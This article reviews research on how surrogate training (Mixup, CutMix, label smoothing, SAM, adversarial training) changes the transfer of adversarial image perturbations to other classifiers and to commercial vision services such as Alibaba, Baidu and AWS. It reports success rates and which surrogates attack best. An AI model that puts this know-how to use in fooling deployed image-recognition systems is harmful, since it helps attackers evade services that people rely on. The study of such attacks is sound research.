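The CutMix target was already 2.3 points more accurate without an attack. If every image that a target classified correctly after the attack was also one it classified correctly before, the attack from the other ResNet50 succeeded on 46.6% of the images that the standard target originally classified correctly, and on 44.8% of those that the CutMix target did. For the attack from the ResNet152, the rates were 39.7% and 35.0%. The small difference for the ResNet50 attack also suggests that closely matching the surrogate does not always put the standard target at much of a disadvantage.

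The 27-point advantage under the direct FGSM attack is a poor predictor of robustness to transfer attacks or strong direct attacks. Yun and colleagues also relied on direct attacks to support their claim that CutMix improves adversarial robustness. *Region Mixup* (2024), which proposes a variant of Mixup, uses only FGSM for its direct attacks and acknowledges that iterative PGD is strong enough to make any improvement less relevant in practice. It also uses Square Attack with 100 queries per image, but that attack needs no surrogate, so it doesn't measure transfer.

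On CIFAR-10, targets trained with Mixup or CutMix seem hardly any harder to attack than standard ones. At a budget of 8/255, the standard surrogate's success rate was only 2 points lower against the Mixup target than against the standard target, and it was 8 points higher against the CutMix target. A surrogate trained with SAM and a penalty on score gradients had success rates of 96.6% against the standard target, 94.5% against the Mixup target and 97.6% against the CutMix target. The resistance that the Mixup paper reported may depend on ImageNet, on its smaller budget or on its choice of surrogate, but the experiments differ in too many ways to tell which.

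## Does the loss hold across architectures and deployed systems?

The two main studies isolate the effect of mixing only in ResNet surrogates. Vision transformers may also lose transfer, but the published comparison changes several things besides the mixing. On commercial image-recognition services, Zhang and colleagues found clear losses of transfer on Alibaba Cloud and Baidu Cloud. They found almost none on AWS Rekognition, where attacks rarely succeeded even with the standard surrogate.

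### Surrogates outside the ResNet family

To isolate the effect of mixing, a study needs two surrogates with the same architecture, data, optimizer and training length, one trained on mixed images and one on unmixed images. Several other architectures appear in the literature, but without such a pair:

| Surrogate | Training data | Mixing | Does only the mixing differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | Mixup, CutMix | Yes |
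| ResNet50 | ImageNette, after ordinary pretraining on ImageNet | Mixup, CutMix | Yes |
| ResNet18 | ImageNet | Mixup, CutMix | Yes |
| DenseNet121, MobileNetV2 | CIFAR-10, ImageNet | CutMix with a teacher's labels | No, the source of the labels differs too |
| ViT-B/16, ViT-B/32 | A larger dataset, then ImageNet | Mixup with other augmentation | No |
| Swin, ConvNeXt | ImageNet | Probably Mixup and CutMix, as in the usual recipes | No, there is no unmixed version |

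The two main studies use VGG and Inception networks only as targets. VGG16 would be a useful surrogate to add because it lacks the shortcuts between layers that define a ResNet. One existing attack improves transfer by taking more of the gradient through these shortcuts. If mixing changes how much of the gradient flows through them, a VGG surrogate might lose a different amount of transfer than a ResNet.

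None of the leading explanations depends on shortcuts, though. Mixed labels and misaligned gradients could affect any classifier. There is also precedent for a training effect carrying over between architectures. *Defense That Attacks* found that adversarial examples from adversarially trained surrogates did more damage on average than those from standard ones, both from convolutional networks to transformers and in the other direction.

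### Vision transformers

Transformers are often poor surrogates for attacking convolutional networks. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training may partly explain this, because transformers are hard to train and usually need strong augmentation and pretraining on a large dataset.

Their evidence is the comparison, mentioned earlier, between transformers fine-tuned with Mixup and versions trained from scratch with SAM. All four networks come from timm, a public library of image models. The two architectures, ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32, split an image into patches of 16 by 16 and 32 by 32 pixels. The Mixup versions were first trained on a larger dataset, and their fine-tuning also used RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen distortions to each training image.

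The table gives untargeted success with PGD at 16/255 against two of the six convolutional targets:

| Surrogate | Clean accuracy | DenseNet121 | Adversarially trained Inception-ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, Mixup and RandAugment | 84.5% | 37.6% | 27.6% |
| ViT-B/16, SAM | 80.2% | 69.9% | 40.5% |
| ViT-B/32, Mixup and RandAugment | 80.7% | 35.7% | 29.7% |
| ViT-B/32, SAM | 73.7% | 55.8% | 43.9% |

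The SAM versions transferred better to all six targets, by 11 to 32 points for ViT-B/16 and 11 to 20 points for ViT-B/32, although they were 4 and 7 points less accurate on clean images.

The models in each pair differ in pretraining, RandAugment and optimizer as well as in Mixup. The average gaps between the transformers were 22 and 16 points, and SAM alone could account for all of that. On ImageNette, SAM raised the ResNet50 surrogate's average success at the same budget from 59.1% to 86.2%, a gain of 27 points over a standard surrogate trained without mixing.

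The gap is smaller than the ResNet results would suggest. Even with a mixing probability of 0.1, the ImageNette Mixup surrogate averaged 41.2%, 45 points below the SAM surrogate. Perhaps mixing harms transformers less, SAM helps them less, or the large pretraining dataset made up for some of the harm. Results from the four public networks can't distinguish these explanations.

A fair test could copy the ImageNette experiment by taking a transformer pretrained without mixing and fine-tuning it twice from the same weights, once with Mixup and once without. Pretraining would also avoid the low accuracy that transformers tend to reach when trained on little data without strong augmentation.

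### Are the attacks too weak for transformers?

Naseer and colleagues proposed a different explanation in 2022. As Zhang and colleagues summarise it, adversarial examples made on transformers transfer poorly because existing attacks are too weak to exploit the models' full potential. On this view, a transformer may contain the information needed for a transferable perturbation, but an attack designed for convolutional networks fails to use it.

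The two explanations are compatible, and Zhang and colleagues present theirs as complementary. Their results give some support to both. In the earlier averages, momentum and random resizing greatly helped the Mixup-trained ViT-B/16, so plain PGD had left much of that model's potential as a surrogate unused. But they helped the SAM version about as much.

For ViT-B/32, the stronger attack narrowed the gap to 0.5, 0.9 and 3.2 points against three of the six targets, but the SAM version still led by 11 to 18 points against the other three. If weak attacks fully explained the gap, a stronger attack would probably close it more evenly. However, momentum and resizing are general-purpose additions, and an attack built for transformers might do better.

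### Three commercial services

A commercial service returns labels with confidence scores, and these labels don't match ImageNet's classes. For example, it might correctly label a photograph of a baseball "sports" and "sphere". Zhang and colleagues therefore scored the answers with code that Mao, Fu and colleagues had released with *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022), an earlier study of attacks on such services.

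For each class, Mao and colleagues listed the service's labels that count as equivalent. They ignored labels with a confidence below 50% on AWS and Google, or below 10% on Alibaba and Baidu. An untargeted attack succeeds if no remaining label is equivalent to the correct class. A targeted attack succeeds if any remaining label is equivalent to the attacker's target class, even if a correct label is also present.

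Zhang and colleagues submitted images perturbed on their ImageNette surrogates. These are the untargeted success rates, with each cell giving the result at 8/255 first and at 16/255 second:

| Surrogate | AWS | Baidu | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9.4%, 13.4% | 30.0%, 53.8% | 18.6%, 52.2% |
| Mixup | 8.6%, 10.8% | 20.4%, 39.6% | 12.4%, 33.8% |
| CutMix | 8.0%, 10.8% | 19.4%, 35.0% | 12.4%, 29.2% |
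| Label smoothing | 9.6%, 12.0% | 23.4%, 43.0% | 12.2%, 33.6% |
| SAM | 10.2%, 16.4% | 37.2%, 59.2% | 36.2%, 68.2% |
| SAM with a penalty on the loss gradient | 11.0%, 28.4% | 54.2%, 63.8% | 55.8%, 93.4% |

Surrogates trained with Mixup or CutMix did worse than the standard surrogate in all 12 untargeted comparisons and in 11 of the 12 targeted ones, with a tie in the other. At 16/255 on Alibaba, the targeted rate was 6.4% with the standard surrogate, 2.8% with Mixup and 3.0% with CutMix.

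The results have no error bars, but every rate is a multiple of 0.2%, which suggests that each test used 500 images. If so, the gap between the standard and Mixup surrogates is about six standard errors on Alibaba (18.4 points) and more than four on Baidu (14.2 points). The gap on AWS (2.6 points) is only slightly more than one standard error and could be due to chance.

AWS probably shows so small a loss because few attacks transferred to it from any surrogate. At 8/255, untargeted success rates on AWS ranged only from 7.8% to 11.4% across all the surrogates in the study. Many of these successes may be images that AWS would have mislabelled without any attack. If AWS mislabelled 8% of the images anyway, the attack itself would account for 5.4 points at 16/255 with the standard surrogate and 2.8 points with either mixed surrogate, a loss of about half.

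The targeted rates on AWS at 16/255 are even odder, because they all exceed the untargeted rates. They were 23.8% for both the standard and Mixup surrogates and 23.0% for CutMix. Broad labels may explain this. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that their lists include some categories as general as "sports", which inflate the targeted rate. A photograph could then match the attacker's chosen class by chance, whichever surrogate produced the perturbation.

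Training surrogates with Mixup reduced the number of successful untargeted attacks on Alibaba by 35%, and CutMix reduced it by 44%. Against the four laboratory targets at the same budget, the reductions were 30% for Mixup and 45% for CutMix at a mixing probability of 0.1, and 57% and 72% at 0.9. Zhang and colleagues don't state which probability they used for the surrogates in the commercial tests, so the results could reflect mild mixing with a loss similar to the laboratory's, or strong mixing with a smaller loss.

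Noise may also hide part of the loss. In a separate experiment, Mao and colleagues randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 25/255). They redrew the noise up to 1,000 times until it fooled their surrogate, without using gradients. These images fooled AWS 16.5% of the time, Alibaba 25.4%, Baidu 36.7% and Google 39.1%.

Zhang and colleagues used a smaller budget and report no baseline for noise alone, so some of their successes may also have had little to do with the surrogate's gradient. If noise at 16/255 fooled Alibaba on 15% of images, for example, subtracting those would leave success rates of 37.2% with the standard surrogate and 18.8% with Mixup. The loss would then be about a half instead of a third.

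These measurements date from 2023. The companies can replace their models at any time, and outsiders don't know how the models were trained. Even if the targets were trained on mixed images, the mixed surrogates would probably still have done worse than the standard one, as they did against such targets on CIFAR-10.

### Why Mao and colleagues saw almost no effect

In 2022, Mao and colleagues concluded that neither data augmentation nor adversarial training of the surrogate was strongly related to attack success on commercial services. Zhang and colleagues present their results as contradicting this. For mixing, the two studies mostly do not conflict, because the 2022 study did not test Mixup or CutMix. Its augmentation consisted of colour changes, flips, rotations, and changes of position and perspective, and every image kept its one-hot label.

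The 2022 study was much broader. According to their slides, Mao and colleagues tried 180 combinations of surrogate and attack, with 200 original images for each. They attacked Google Cloud Vision as well as the other three services, and tested both object and gender recognition. They then used linear regression to estimate how much each factor changed the success rate while the others varied.

| | Mao and colleagues, 2022 | Zhang and colleagues, 2023 |
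|---|---|---|
| Services | AWS, Baidu, Alibaba, Google | AWS, Baidu, Alibaba |
| Surrogates | Mainly ResNet18, 34 and 50, with some VGG and Inception networks | ResNet50 |
| Augmentation | Colour and geometric changes | Mixup, CutMix, Cutout, label smoothing |
| Pretrained surrogates for objects | Only the last layer retrained | Whole network fine-tuned |
| Attacks | Nine, averaged | One, PGD |

For objects, augmentation raised the untargeted success rate by an estimated 0.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.3 to 0.5 depending on the regression. It lowered the targeted rate by 0.6 points. The service being attacked accounted for 64.5% of the variation in untargeted success. Pretraining, adversarial training and augmentation together added 1.1 points to that share, and the choice of attack added another 24 points.

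The way they trained their surrogates limited the effect augmentation could have. For object recognition, they froze all but the last layer of each pretrained network, so augmentation could not change the features that largely determine the direction of the input gradient. In the regression, augmentation raised untargeted success by 1.4 points on a ResNet18 trained from scratch, but the effect disappeared on a pretrained one, which fits this explanation.

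For gender recognition, the whole network was retrained from a pretrained ResNet18, and augmenting its training images made the services mistake men for women 3.8 points more often. Ordinary augmentation can thus affect transfer when it changes the features the network learns, and in this case it helped the attacker.

Averaging over nine attacks also makes differences between surrogates harder to see. Three of the attacks search for the smallest perturbation that fools the surrogate, and such perturbations rarely transferred. Across all combinations, the average untargeted success rate on objects was only 7.1% on AWS and 6.4% on Alibaba, so even a large relative effect would change it by only a few percentage points.

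The closest counterpart to this augmentation in the 2023 tests is Cutout, which also does not change the labels. At 16/255, attacks from Cutout surrogates succeeded 13.0% of the time on AWS and 48.4% on Baidu, compared with 13.4% and 53.8% for the standard surrogate. The two studies' results are fairly consistent for augmentation that keeps the original labels, but only the later study tested mixing.

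The results conflict more on adversarial training. In the 2022 regression, adversarially training the surrogate raised untargeted success by about one point. In 2023, mild adversarial training raised success on Alibaba from 52.2% to 82.6% at a perturbation budget of 16/255. Stronger adversarial training raised it to 60.0%, and at 8/255 it did worse than standard training. Averaging results from many weak attacks and a single adversarial training setting could hide this pattern.

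Mao and colleagues found another case in which accuracy did not predict transfer well. Pretraining made the surrogates about 5% more accurate at recognising objects, but it lowered untargeted success by 1.8 points and raised targeted success by 2.0 points. Because of this result, they cautioned against explaining transfer by a single notion of similarity between models.

### What comes with a downloaded network

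Few attackers need to train an ImageNet surrogate, because libraries such as timm and torchvision distribute trained networks. Comparing distributed weights trained with and without mixing could extend the evidence to more architectures, but the effect of mixing is hard to isolate because newer recipes often introduce it together with label smoothing, longer training and other changes.

Models with the same name can be trained very differently. Torchvision's older ResNet50 weights come from 90 epochs of ordinary training, while its newer ones come from 600 epochs with Mixup, CutMix, label smoothing, random erasing of image regions and several other changes.

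If the newer weights transferred worse, mixing would be only one possible cause. Label smoothing also reduces transfer, and longer training and random erasing, which resembles Cutout, might too. Simply comparing the old and new weights would therefore probably exaggerate the effect of mixing.

Comparing the two files would still show which one an attacker should download. Isolating the effect of mixing would require repeating the newer recipe with only Mixup and CutMix removed. A further run without label smoothing would also help, because the mixed labels are already soft and the two effects may not simply add up.

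### Surrogate training in recent benchmarks

Recent studies control the attack much more carefully than the surrogate's training. The benchmark in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* runs its attacks with a common perturbation budget of 16/255, a step size of 1.6/255, and 10 iterations for untargeted attacks or 300 for targeted ones. Its evaluation settings identify the default surrogate only by its architecture, ResNet-50.

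Transfer rates can differ widely between studies even when the surrogate architecture and budget are the same. In the benchmark, a plain iterative attack on the ResNet-50 fooled VGG-16 36.5% of the time and MobileNet-v2 33.6%. At the same budget, PGD on the standard ImageNette ResNet-50 reached 61.7% and 49.3% against the same two architectures. More classes usually make an untargeted attack easier, so the 1,000-class benchmark might have been expected to give the higher rates. The difference could come from fine-tuning, the choice of images, the number of rounds, or surrogate weights trained with a recipe that included mixing.

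The surrogate's training could change which attack looks best. Jiang and Chen found that it changes the benefit of random resizing. On the benchmark's ResNet-50, one-step FGSM transferred better than the plain iterative attack to all seven other undefended models, including 54.6% against 36.5% on VGG-16. Mao and colleagues also found that FGSM beat PGD on commercial services. Repeating the benchmark's comparison on a standard ResNet-50 and one trained with Mixup or CutMix would show whether this ranking depends on the surrogate's training.

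*Defense That Attacks* made training its main subject and covered 36 architectures, but it controlled only one side of the comparison. It trained the robust networks itself, without additional augmentation for the convolutional ones. For the standard networks, it downloaded weights from TensorFlow's collection and did not describe their recipes. The attacks used four small surrogates, DenseNet121, EfficientNet-B0, MobileNetV2 and ViT-Tiny/16, each in a standard and a robust version. These are the average accuracies of the targets under attack, where a lower figure means better transfer:

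| Surrogate | Standard targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Against standard targets, the robust surrogates lead by only 6.3 points, about as much as the ResNet18 surrogate lost with Mixup on ImageNet in the experiments by Yang and colleagues. If some of the downloaded surrogates were trained on mixed images or smoothed labels, part of the apparent benefit of adversarial training could come from that training having weakened the standard surrogates. The 35-point lead against adversarially trained targets is probably too large to explain this way.
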